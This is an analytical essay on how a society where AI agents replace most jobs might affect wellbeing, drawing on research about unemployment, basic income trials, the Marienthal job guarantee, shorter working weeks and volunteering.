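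Social contact should be easier. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that those who drop out of clubs and outings do so largely because they can't afford them. Some mix mainly with other jobless people, perhaps to avoid being judged. A secure income and the end of stigma would help with both problems, and friends would be free at the same time. Couples who retire together also tend to do better than those who retire at different times. But people would probably mix with a narrower range of others. A hospital porter spends his shift with surgeons, cleaners and patients he would never have chosen as friends, and few hobbies bring together such different people.

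Collective purpose is the benefit most likely to suffer more as joblessness spreads. A retired woman who looks after her grandson is useful partly because his parents are at work. If they were at home too, she could still enjoy the afternoon, but they wouldn't depend on her. Food banks and charity shops would also need fewer volunteers if nobody was poor. Ending the stigma would not make people feel useful again, because stigma didn't cause the loss. Chan and colleagues report that older people seem to benefit from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week, so people may need far less collective purpose than a full-time job supplies. But the benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated, which is hard to arrange if an agent could do the task better.

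In Paul and colleagues' figures, activity matters least to mental health once people have the other benefits. It may matter more to physical health and memory, which their study didn't cover.

### A rough calculation

The figures from Paul and colleagues also allow a rough guess at how much of the harm would remain if money and stigma were no longer problems. Multiplying each gap by its regression weight and adding the results gives one total for unemployed people and another for retirees, who stand in for people with no job and no stigma. Paul and colleagues didn't calculate either total. The retiree total sets the money gap to zero, on the assumption that everyone has a secure income, and the time-structure gap to zero, because Paul and colleagues list no significant gap for retirees.

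| Benefit | Weight | Gap, unemployed people | Loss, unemployed people | Gap, retirees | Loss, retirees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Status | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.122 | 0.16 | 0.021 |
| Time structure | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.089 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Collective purpose | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.072 | 0.56 | 0.090 |
| Social contact | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.020 | 1.05 | 0.053 |
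| Activity | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| **Total** | | | **0.46** | | **0.19** |

On these figures, unemployed people's mental health would be about 0.46 standard deviations worse than employed people's. The gap would shrink to about 0.19 in a society where nobody needed a job or looked down on people without one. Nearly half of that smaller gap would come from lacking a collective purpose.

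The second total depends heavily on its assumptions. If retirees lacked as much time structure as unemployed people do, the total would rise to 0.28. The gaps for the two groups also come from different sets of studies. In studies that compared the two groups directly, retirees had collective purpose 0.25 standard deviations higher than unemployed people did. Subtracting that from the gap for unemployed people leaves a gap of 0.20 for retirees, which lowers the total to 0.13.

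This is an illustration, not a prediction, mainly because the weights are correlations. Both totals are probably too high for the same reason. Gedikli and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which unemployed people's mental health was 0.54 standard deviations worse than employed people's, close to the 0.46 here. But when people moved from work into unemployment, their mental health worsened by only 0.19 standard deviations. The true losses might therefore be a half or a third of those in the table.

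Today's norms also affect every number in the calculation. People may value feeling useful as much as they do because their societies admire usefulness, and that could change if society did. Retirees are also older than most of the people agents would replace, which probably accounts for some of their isolation. Even the direction of the result is in doubt, because several of the studies that used pension ages to estimate the effect of retiring found that people gained purpose or a sense of control. The calculation can reasonably support only a guess about which losses would remain if poverty and stigma disappeared, and the most likely is the loss of feeling useful.

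### The transition

A society would first go through a long period in which some people had lost their jobs and others hadn't. Chan and colleagues expect the norm that people should work to persist if AI replaces people unevenly, because those who still have jobs would sustain it. They cite a recent American poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

Howley and Knight's estimates give some idea of how the total harm might rise and fall. In their neighbourhoods, the gap between employed and unemployed people is about $1.96 - 2.52u$ points, where $u$ is the share of adults out of work. Multiplying the gap by that share gives the average loss per adult, a step Howley and Knight don't take themselves:

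$$\text{average loss} = u \times (1.96 - 2.52u)$$

This comes to 0.07 points when 4% of adults are out of work. It peaks at 0.38 when 39% are, because many people are then jobless and each still suffers considerably. It returns to zero at 78%, though everything above 56% is extrapolation. The formula treats a correlation as an effect. It also assumes that attitudes adjust as fast as joblessness rises, whereas residents of these neighbourhoods had probably had years to get used to it. If attitudes hadn't changed at all by the time 39% were out of work, the loss would be twice as large.

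People who kept their jobs would suffer too. Chen and Hou found that each extra percentage point of regional unemployment is associated with a drop in life satisfaction across the whole working-age population, of 0.017 standard deviations in Germany and 0.009 in the United States. In Germany, a ten-point rise would therefore correspond to a drop of 0.17 standard deviations. The newly unemployed would each lose 0.47 standard deviations directly, but that loss averages only about 0.05 across everyone. Regions with high unemployment have other problems that may explain part of this, and in Canada higher regional unemployment was associated with higher life satisfaction. Still, fear of losing a job could plausibly harm more people than unemployment itself.

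Because of the norm, people would also keep looking for jobs that no longer existed. Clark found that the people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were somewhat more likely to look for work and less likely to stay unemployed. Stutzer and Lalive found that unemployed people got jobs faster where the norm was stronger. The misery is useful to some extent while there are jobs to find, but after that it only prolongs the search, which unemployed people interviewed in Berlin rated as by far the worst part of their day.

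East Germany shows how long the expectation that everyone should work can last. The communist state required women as well as men to work, and people who persistently refused could be imprisoned for up to five years. Shortly before reunification, about 90% of East German women aged 15 to 59 were in the labour force, compared with 58% in the West. Günther, Conradi and Hetschko (2025), in *Socialism, Identity and the Well-Being of Unemployed Women*, used surveys from 1991 to 2020 to compare women from East and West Germany. East German women who had grown up after 1945 lost more satisfaction when they became unemployed than West German women did, and about as much as men. Women born in the East after 1974, who had spent their whole working lives in a reunified country, were hurt no less by unemployment than those born earlier.

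The legal duty to work had gone, but the expectation had survived into another generation. Reunified Germany was also a society of workers, so these women had little reason to abandon the expectation. It might fade faster where few people had jobs. A more hopeful finding from the same study is that East German women who had grown up before the division did not suffer in this way. So the norm for women had changed within about one generation, among those who grew up seeing most women work. Children who grew up seeing most adults live respectably without jobs might likewise feel no shame about not having one.

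That would come too late for their parents, who would have grown up expecting to have a job. The oldest could take an early pension and call themselves retired. A thirty-year-old who lost her job to an agent would have no such word for herself, and she might spend decades among people who still asked what she did for a living.

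## Can income without work replace what work gave?

If AI agents replaced a thirty-year-old worker, the government could pay her every month even if it had no job to offer her. The payments would keep her out of poverty, but they might not give her company, standing or a sense of being useful. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, the economist Stevenson (2019) distinguishes replacing income from replacing these other benefits of work, and expects lost income to be easier to replace than lost status.

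There is now a good deal of evidence on the effects of regular cash payments. Since 2018, more than 150 American programmes have paid a "guaranteed income", usually to poorer people, and The 19th (2024) reports more than 50,000 recipients. None of these programmes resembles a world without work, but the larger trials in America and Europe recorded how people felt and how they spent their time.

### What the trials paid and found

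The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* describes the OpenResearch study as the largest randomised trial of a guaranteed income in the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, founded OpenResearch and thinks AI may make some form of basic income necessary. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The participants were low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas or Illinois, and 58% had a job at the start. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the effects on work and time.

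The German pilot was much smaller and paid more per person. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) studied people of the same ages who lived alone on modest incomes, 94% of whom were in paid work. The March 2026 update follows them until 18 months after the payments stopped.

Of these trials, only Finland's focused on unemployed people. The government chose participants at random, and they couldn't refuse. The payment replaced their unemployment benefit, so those who stayed jobless had no more money than before, but they no longer had to look for work or join job programmes to receive it. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues used official records to re-examine the results in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*.

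The table also includes an earlier trial in Stockton, California, which West and Castro (2023) describe in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*. Effects are in standard deviations where the researchers reported them that way.

| Trial | Monthly payment | Recipients and comparison group | Wellbeing during the payments | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | $1,000 for three years | 1,000 and 2,000 (who got $50) | Better in the first year | No, gone by the second year |
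| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 for three years | 107 and 1,580 | Mental health 0.31, life satisfaction 0.43, purpose 0.25 | About 91% of the overall gain remained after the payments ended |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 for two years | 2,000 and about 173,000 | Less strain, depression and loneliness, and less psychiatric care | Largely faded |
| Stockton, 2019–21 | $500 for two years | 131 and 200 | Better psychological health before the pandemic | No lasting gain |

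The Finnish evidence is stronger for visits to the doctor than for medication. During the trial, recipients were 1.5 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a psychiatric contact in primary care, against a usual rate of 6.6%. The difference had been 0.4 points before the trial and fell to 0.1 afterwards. For psychiatric drugs, the difference was 1.6 points during the trial, but half of it had existed beforehand. The survey results could overstate recipients' well-being if contented recipients were more likely to answer the phone, but the medical records don't depend on survey participation.

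### Why the Germans gained and the Americans didn't

The American and German trials paid similar sums to people of similar ages for the same length of time, but reached very different results. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the American payments greatly reduced stress, but only briefly, and that mental health was no better after the first year.

Bohmann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to control over the money. German recipients lived alone and could each spend €1,200 as they pleased, while an American recipient's $1,000 went into a household that averaged three people. Germans also had health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they could use the money for things other than emergencies.

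They also suggest, citing Jahoda, that working less may have cost the Americans some of what a job provides. This can explain very little. The payments reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points, so to cancel an average gain of 0.31 standard deviations, each person who stopped working would have had to lose

$$\frac{0.31}{0.041} \approx 7.6 \text{ standard deviations}$$

which is many times any estimate of the harm of unemployment.

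The German gains are too large to be a fluke of a small sample, but there are two reasons for caution. Two million people had applied, and those who didn't get the money may have been disappointed, which would make the gains look larger. Bohmann and colleagues think this unlikely to explain much, because the comparison group's mental health hardly changed. The gain in life satisfaction, relative to the money spent, is also twenty times the gain among Swedish lottery winners. The researchers argue that regular payments may do more good than a windfall, but that may not fully explain such a large difference.

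Recipients saved about €455 a month more than they otherwise would have, or some €16,000 over the three years. Many presumably still had part of it eighteen months later, so the persistence of the effects also doesn't prove that three years of cash changes people permanently.

### Free hours and company

American recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Vivalt and colleagues had participants record whole days on a phone app, and found that most of the freed time went to leisure. The data ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job-hunting or self-improvement. Time with friends, with children and alone hardly changed.

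The average drop of 1.3 hours a week seems to come mostly from people who had no job at all, rather than from people who worked slightly shorter hours. If 4.1% of recipients, or about forty people in a group of 1,000, gave up or didn't take a 32-hour-a-week job, that alone would account for the whole drop. Researchers can't identify these people, because many other recipients would have been out of work anyway, so the trial can't show how people fared when they had an income and the entire week free.

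German recipients spent more time with their friends (9.8 hours a week, compared with 8.5) without leaving their jobs. They also spent more on travel and leisure, so the money may have helped by covering fares and meals out. This fits the evidence that jobless people drop out of social life largely because they can't afford it. But recipients were not clearly more satisfied with their social lives, and the small increase in volunteering could be due to chance.

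Cash therefore helps somewhat with social contact, at least for people living alone. These trials show no sign that it gives anyone a daily schedule. The German participants already had one from their jobs, and the Americans who worked less did not replace their shifts with anything the researchers could detect.

### Planning and refusing

If Fryer was right, a dependable income should strengthen personal agency most, including people's power to refuse what they dislike. Recipients in Germany felt 0.32 standard deviations more autonomous. When researchers asked them at the end to describe in their own words what the money had done, 72% mentioned financial security and 25% mentioned freedom of choice. Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) reports greater self-determination in Stockton too.

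The Finnish trial gave most recipients the power to refuse work without giving them more money. Kela, the agency that ran it, reports in *Basic income experiment* (2020) that recipients were more confident about their future and their ability to influence society. Salokangas and colleagues cite research that found they were also more likely to vote. But the minority who found work kept the payment on top of their wages and ended up €5,900 better off than workers in the comparison group, so extra money may explain part of the improvement. The freedom led to few visible changes in how people lived, since recipients were no more likely to move house or have children.

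American recipients did not hold better jobs, even though being able to refuse a bad job should lead to better ones. Those who looked for work applied for slightly fewer jobs, which might mean they were choosier, but Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a rise in wages of more than 58 cents an hour. In Germany, recipients' satisfaction with work rose by about 0.24 standard deviations in the second half of the trial, even though Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that they were no more likely to change jobs. Perhaps knowing they could leave made their jobs easier to bear.

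The bargaining power that an unconditional income gives workers would largely disappear along with their jobs. A cashier who gets €1,200 a month whether or not she works can tell her manager that she won't work Sundays, and he may listen because he needs somebody at the till. If machines run the till, he no longer needs her and she loses that leverage. She could still plan ahead and wouldn't have to answer to the job centre, but her income would depend entirely on whoever paid it.

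### Status and being useful

The strongest evidence that cash can raise purpose is the German figure of 0.25 standard deviations, but it is less reliable than the other figures. By chance, recipients started with 0.13 standard deviations less purpose than the comparison group. Comparing the two groups during the trial, without adjusting for that gap, gives a difference of only about 0.12. People who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to their normal level on the next, with or without a payment, so the true effect is probably between the two figures.

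The effect is also on purpose in general, since the survey asked how meaningful people found their lives. Someone might answer that by thinking of a long trip as readily as of something they did for others. Nearly all the respondents also had jobs, so the money added to whatever collective purpose they got from work rather than replacing it.

Recipients did become more generous. They gave 7% to 8% of the payment to charities, friends and family, and 63% mentioned giving when they described what the money had changed. Helping a sister with her rent is a way of being useful, but it would be less useful if she received the same income.

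The trials offer little evidence on status, but one American result hints that money does not replace the status that work gives. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the comparison group, where 31% did. More medical care could explain this by leading to more diagnoses. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people who work less may come to think of themselves as disabled because this lessens the stigma of having no job. If so, the income did not remove that stigma. The difference had faded by the last survey, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the refugee camp experiment, where cash without work did not improve men's sense of their value to their families.

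### What a temporary payment can't show

A person who knows that the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job. A lifelong income might lead many more people to stop working. It might also give people more peace of mind, because they could make long-term plans around it. The trials may therefore understate both of these effects of a lifelong income.

The trials are also too small to show how a whole community would change. When 107 people in a country of more than 80 million receive a basic income, their friends still go to work and still expect them to. The payments can't change what a neighbourhood thinks of people without jobs, or how many clubs meet there during working hours. Small trials also can't show the effect of the taxes that would pay for a national scheme. A Canadian experiment in the 1970s came closer by offering a guaranteed income to a whole town, and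 fewer residents went into hospital with mental health problems, but the town still had jobs. Alaska pays all its residents a dividend every year with no end date, but in 2019 it was $1,606, too little to live on.

These limits bias the results in different directions. Recipients still faced the social norm of working, which should make life without a job look worse than it would be if joblessness were ordinary. Most of the Germans still had colleagues and a working week, so their results should overstate how well income can replace work. A longer or larger trial in today's economy would fix neither problem.

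### Would the extra income make people happier?

If AI made a whole economy richer, people would have more than a replacement for their wages. Whether that would make them happier is an old question in economics, and Stevenson applies the research to AI in a later paper, *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. Both between countries and within them, average life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income:

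$$\text{life satisfaction} = a + b \ln(\text{income})$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $b$ is how steeply satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Doubling someone's income therefore adds the same amount of satisfaction, about $0.69b$, whether she starts with $10,000 or $100,000. Stevenson finds no income at which the gains clearly stop, but an extra dollar raises a poor person's satisfaction much more than a rich person's.

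The distribution of the gains can therefore matter as much as their size. Suppose an economy has two people, one with an income of $20,000 a year and the other with $200,000, and AI doubles their combined income to $440,000.

| What happens to the growth | Poorer person | Richer person | Change in average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poorer person gets all of it | $240,000 | $200,000 | 1.24b |
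| Both incomes double | $40,000 | $400,000 | 0.69b |
| The richer person gets all of it | $20,000 | $420,000 | 0.37b |
| The poorer person's income also halves | $10,000 | $430,000 | 0.04b |

The last row, where the economy has doubled and average satisfaction has hardly moved, is the case to worry about if wages fall while profits go to the owners of AI. Something like the third row happened in Britain between about 1760 and 1840, when output per head grew while real wages stagnated or barely rose, and many workers died before people like them saw any benefit. Economists mostly agree that this time the gains would be large enough to compensate the workers who lose out. When a panel of 41 economists considered that question about robots and AI in 2017, none disagreed, but whether anybody would pay the compensation is a political matter.

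Even a fair distribution of income might raise happiness less than the formula implies, because the formula applies only when other things stay equal. Americans have become less happy since the early 1990s, although the country has grown richer. Stevenson blames this partly on unequal gains and partly on isolation. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of that decline came before the pandemic. The countries in her data also grew rich while most of their adults worked, so the curve isn't evidence of what happens when income rises because people are no longer needed.

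The link between income and purpose is much weaker. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, largely because they were more religious. Japan's government has begun asking people how much *ikigai* (whatever makes life worth living) they feel. Richer people report somewhat more of it, but volunteering and taking part in community life are much more strongly linked to it than income is. Having ikigai may, however, lead people to volunteer.

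Stevenson's most telling case is the American housewife of the 1950s and early 1960s. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners had taken over much of her hardest work, and in a prosperous family she had enough to live on. At first the machines didn't give her more free time, because standards rose, and in 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many felt that this work no longer served much purpose, a feeling the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". The comparison isn't exact, since the income was usually the husband's and a wife had far less freedom than someone with a basic income of her own. Still, these women didn't say they lacked money. Many of them, and more of their daughters, found part of what was missing in paid work.

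## Can guaranteed jobs, shorter hours or civic roles replace employment?

If AI agents did most of the work, bored people with enough to live on could not simply find a job, as the daughters of the 1950s housewives did. A government could offer them more than money by creating jobs for them, sharing out the remaining hours of work, or organising useful unpaid work. Researchers have tested versions of all these policies, but only in places where most adults had ordinary jobs.

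### Marienthal's guaranteed jobs

Marienthal is now part of Gramatneusiedl, a municipality in Lower Austria. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service promised a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months, and 112 people qualified. Kasy and Lehner, who had helped design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

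Participants first spent about eight weeks in compulsory training and counselling. They could then refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted. Twenty-two people went to ordinary employers, who received a wage subsidy for a year, and 45 joined a new social enterprise. Another 13 found work without a subsidy. The guaranteed jobs paid the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for each occupation, about €1,500 a month, when the local average wage was €3,308. People with other obligations could work part-time, and those in poor health got tasks they could manage.

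The social enterprise mostly employed carpenters, tailors, gardeners and renovators, and participants could propose their own projects. They restored furniture, helped elderly residents with daily tasks, planned a cycle path, and grew vegetables that anyone could pick for free. Werner V., who was sixty and had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, began archiving the history of Marienthal with the local museum.

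Kasy and Lehner evaluated the scheme in three ways. They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people and chose at random which member of each pair would start first. The early group was due to start work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021, so they surveyed both groups in February, when most of the early group had started and the late group was still waiting. To measure the effect on the whole municipality, they compared Gramatneusiedl with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of similar towns that had closely matched its unemployment rate over the previous decade. They also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, in 2021 and again in 2022.

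In the randomised comparison, average income was €1,280 a month in the early group and €888 in the late group. The table gives the other main results on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is always better. The last column shows the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the scheme had no effect.

| Outcome | Early group | Late group | Difference | Probability if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
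| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Freedom from depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 31% |
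| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 61% |

The difference in employment between these groups was only about half the difference in their plans, so the effect of having a job may be about twice these figures.

Kasy and Lehner's randomised comparison doesn't establish the large gains in time structure and collective purpose that they list in their conclusion. Only 43 people answered these questions, which may have been too few to detect an effect. Judging from the margins of error, the estimated rise in collective purpose was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Paul and colleagues found a gap of 0.45 between employed and unemployed people, so a rise of 0.3 would matter if a larger trial confirmed it.

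People felt more recognised but rated their social status no higher, possibly because the late group's status had already risen. Both groups in Gramatneusiedl scored about 0.60 for status in 2021, while unemployed people in the other towns scored 0.50, and the gap was 0.13 a year later. The promise of a job may have been enough to make people feel better about their position. However, only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, compared with three quarters in Gramatneusiedl, so the respondents may not be comparable. Neither comparison showed a clear improvement in physical health, anxiety or depression.

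The pilot also can't show whether the job or the extra money caused the gains. Kasy and Lehner think an extra €390 a month is too little to explain such large effects. But relief from financial strain was one of the clearest gains, and in the German basic income trial, cash improved the wellbeing of people who already had jobs. The refugee camp experiment is better evidence because both groups received the same amount of money.

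Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5% of the working-age population, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Short-term unemployment didn't clearly rise, so there is no sign that guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones. The scheme cost the authorities €1,092 a month per person, 28% more than they spent on similar people elsewhere.

These results are encouraging for a country with a few long-term unemployed people in each town. In an economy run by agents, the municipality would have to find useful tasks for thousands of residents rather than a few dozen. It could also expect less help from private employers, since they had most often hired participants as office clerks.

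### Eight hours a week

Governments might not need to create so many jobs if people could get the benefits of employment from far fewer hours of work. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues looked for the fewest working hours that benefit mental health. They used annual interviews from a British survey, covering 2009 to 2018, to track how the mental health of 71,113 people changed when their working hours changed.

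The next table shows how much better people's mental health was when they worked than when they didn't, on a 0-to-36 scale. "Inactive" people are outside the labour force, for example because of illness or family duties. The researchers held household income constant, so the gains should not simply reflect higher pay.

| Weekly hours | Unemployed men | Unemployed women | Inactive men | Inactive women |
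|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.83 |
| 16 to 20 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.56 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| 36 to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.64 (not significant) | 0.73 |

The University of Cambridge's *One day of paid work a week is all we need* reports that the risk of mental health problems fell by an average of 30% when people took up paid work of eight hours or less a week. It reports no evidence that working longer brings further benefit.

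That is a fair summary for women, who got at least 80% of the full-time gain from a single day, but it is less convincing for men. Unemployed men got about 62% of the full-time gain from up to eight hours, though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0 points. Inactive men showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours. Men who already had jobs had worse mental health when they worked 8 to 16 hours than when they worked full-time. Life satisfaction rose among men at eight hours or less, but among women only at 20 to 24 hours.

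People who work one day a week are also unusual. Someone might take a Saturday shift because she is recovering from an illness, and the recovery could explain why she feels better. Kamerāde and colleagues found that people's earlier mental health mostly didn't predict their later hours, but that check could miss an improvement that began between two interviews. They also note that they measured changes over only about a year and knew little about the quality of the jobs.

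The other difficulty is that these people lived where full-time work was normal. A woman with a Saturday job could say that she worked in a shop, while others kept it running the rest of the week. If everybody worked one day a week, her short hours would no longer seem odd, but she might hardly get to know colleagues who came in on different days. It's unclear whether the study overstates or understates what eight hours of work would do for her in that situation.

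Even so, the figures make a good case for sharing out work when there is little of it. Suppose there are 100 unemployed women and 800 hours of work a week. An employer could give 20 of them full-time jobs or all of them one day each. Adding up the gains from the table gives

$$20 \times 1.16 \approx 23 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad 100 \times 0.93 = 93 \text{ points}$$

For unemployed men the totals would be 36 and 111. Sharing the work gives the larger total as long as eight hours bring more than a fifth of the benefit of forty, which seems likely even if the study's estimates are too optimistic. Some work is harder to divide, though. A surgeon who operated one day a week would take much longer to become good at surgery.

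Few people could live on one day's pay. Kamerāde and colleagues therefore want hours to fall for everyone as productivity grows, so that nobody loses income. If output per hour grew by 2.5% a year and workers took all of it as free time, they could have a four-day week in nine years, because

$$1.025^{9} \approx 1.25 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

At the 0.8% annual growth that RBC's economists recently reported, American output per worker would take 28 years to rise by 25%, enough to produce in four days what now takes five. Agents could speed this up enormously, but workers would get the free time only if they could claim a share of what the agents produced.

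### The four-day week

Employers have tested smaller reductions. In a typical trial of the four-day week, employees work one day less for full pay and try to produce as much as before. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026) summarises trials in six countries that covered 2,896 employees on shorter hours and 285 whose hours stayed the same. Those on shorter hours reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health, while the others reported no such changes. The people whose hours fell most improved most, apparently in part because they slept better and were less tired.

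Employers seem to have lost little. In the 2022 British trial of a four-day week, revenue held steady and staff turnover fell by 57%. But Armitage and colleagues warn that people who like the idea may give answers that favour it, and that earlier trials relied heavily on such answers and had too few people for comparison.

*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of shorter hours at full pay. Most of those that measured mental health found an improvement. The largest study, however, found no significant change in health overall, and manual workers rated theirs worse. It covered 11,607 employees of the French electricity and gas industry, whose week went from 39 hours to 35 under a national reform. Several of the other studies found that women spent more of their new free time on housework and care.

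These trials suggest that people can give up a fifth of their hours and keep most of what a job provides. They provide little evidence about giving up four fifths, because the participants still had colleagues and a timetable for most of the week. They also don't show that shorter hours create jobs for other people. If five people produce in four days what they used to produce in five, their employer has no reason to hire a sixth. Shorter hours create jobs only when hours fall faster than output per hour rises.

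### Volunteering

Some useful work needs no employer. In *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025), Jiang, Yeung and colleagues randomly assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 to volunteer or to join an educational group about mental health. After training, the volunteers spent two hours a week phoning poor older people who lived alone. After six months, the volunteers were noticeably less lonely and more satisfied with their lives.

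At twelve months, only those who had continued for more than two hours a week were still less lonely. The benefit may depend on keeping up the commitment, which would fit Jahoda's view that people need regular obligations. But people chose whether to continue, so those who felt better may have been more willing to do so.

Experience Corps, a larger American programme, asked for a commitment closer to a part-time job. *The Impact of Meaningful Volunteer Engagement in Aging Adults* (Carlson and Rebok, 2019) describes a Baltimore trial of 702 older adults, in which volunteers helped young children in primary schools for 15 hours a week over two school years. According to the *Study protocol of the 'HEAL-HOA' dual randomized controlled trial*, volunteers in the two Experience Corps trials showed improvements in depressive symptoms, social networks, walking speed and memory, compared with people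 on a waiting list.

The evidence that volunteering makes people feel useful is weak. *Is volunteering a public health intervention?*, a review, lists two trials that measured purpose in life and one that measured a sense of usefulness, and none found a significant effect. Another review, *Voluntary work for the physical and mental health of older volunteers*, found only three randomised trials among people aged 65 and over. Many retirees may already feel useful to their families, which would leave less room for improvement than among people who had lost a job at forty. Still, neither these trials nor the Austrian pilot clearly shows that an organised role restores collective purpose, the benefit people would be most likely to lack if nobody needed a job.

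### What people say they would choose

People asked to imagine a world where AI does most work tend to prefer guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. The other 9% had no preference (Perrigo, 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). People who chose jobs mostly talked about identity, purpose and company, while those who chose income talked about freedom and security.

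The question favoured jobs by describing them as having shorter hours and better conditions. Only 27% of respondents thought their present job met their own definition of a good one, so many were choosing between an income and a kind of job they had never had. People who were short of money and also disliked their jobs were about evenly divided. The participants were internet users, and two thirds were under 35, so the percentages don't represent the world's population.

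Some people may also have chosen jobs because they didn't expect the income to last. More than half of the respondents distrusted their governments. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who commented on the survey for Perrigo, thinks people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of receiving a good, stable income from an AI economy. A guaranteed job depends on the government too, but voters may think a job would be harder to take away.

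Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports similar findings from a poll of 12,000 Americans. Asked about a world where machines do almost all paid work, more of them wanted a job guarantee than a basic income. Fewer than 30%, even among the young, welcomed being free to pursue their own interests. The respondents have always lived among people who work, and people are often poor at predicting how they would feel in unfamiliar circumstances. But their preference matters politically, because voters who want jobs may not accept a basic income instead.

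### If an agent could do it better

A guaranteed job might not feel useful if everyone knew that an agent could do it better. Suppose a man in Gramatneusiedl spends a week restoring a chair that a robot could restore in an hour. He may conclude that the municipality invented the job to keep him busy, and being busy does little for mental health by itself. In Gans's model, a job loses part of its meaning once the result no longer depends on the worker. The man's job would lack that part from the start, because it would exist only as long as somebody chose not to use the robot.

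The pilot is a partial answer to this objection. Much of its work was already unnecessary in this sense, since factories make clothes and furniture more cheaply than a village workshop and supermarkets sell vegetables. Participants still felt more recognised. But the objection is about feeling useful, and the pilot's evidence for that benefit was weak.

A better answer is that people sometimes want a person to do the work. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked American voters how people should find purpose if AI keeps taking over work, and one common answer was care and human connection. But only part of care needs to come from a person. An old woman who needs lifting out of bed, or the right pills at the right time, should want whoever or whatever does it most safely. If she wants company, it matters to her that someone has given up an afternoon to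 sit with her. A carer on a guaranteed wage is also there for the money, but so are most carers now, and people still grow fond of them. The greater threat is that she might come to prefer an AI companion that is never tired or late, in which case the carer could hardly feel needed, whatever the government paid.

Teaching is similar. An AI tutor may explain long division better than a retired bus driver, but a seven-year-old might read aloud more willingly to an adult she wants to impress. *Program Practices Predict Intergenerational Interaction Among Children and Adults* describes research in which Experience Corps volunteers felt they had done something for the next generation, and the pupils' reading improved. However, some volunteers felt their talents were wasted. People notice when they aren't really needed, even when no machine is involved, and a job guarantee that sent three helpers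 to every classroom would make that feeling much more common.

In sport, it mostly doesn't matter that machines can outperform people. Motorcycles are faster than sprinters, and people still watch sprinters. Professional sport can't employ many people, because spectators want to see the best, but a town could pay residents to coach children and run weekend leagues. Software might well referee more accurately than a person, but it would be harder to replace a coach who has watched a child miss the goal all winter and then sees her score.

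Whether local projects are worth doing by hand depends on what the residents want. An agent could probably catalogue Werner V.'s documents in an afternoon, but the people of Marienthal would still decide what to remember about their village, and they might rather tell their stories to a neighbour. The cycle path is a harder case. If residents enjoy building it together, the work is worth doing by hand, but if they just want to cycle to the station, they will resent waiting an extra year so that the builders can feel useful.

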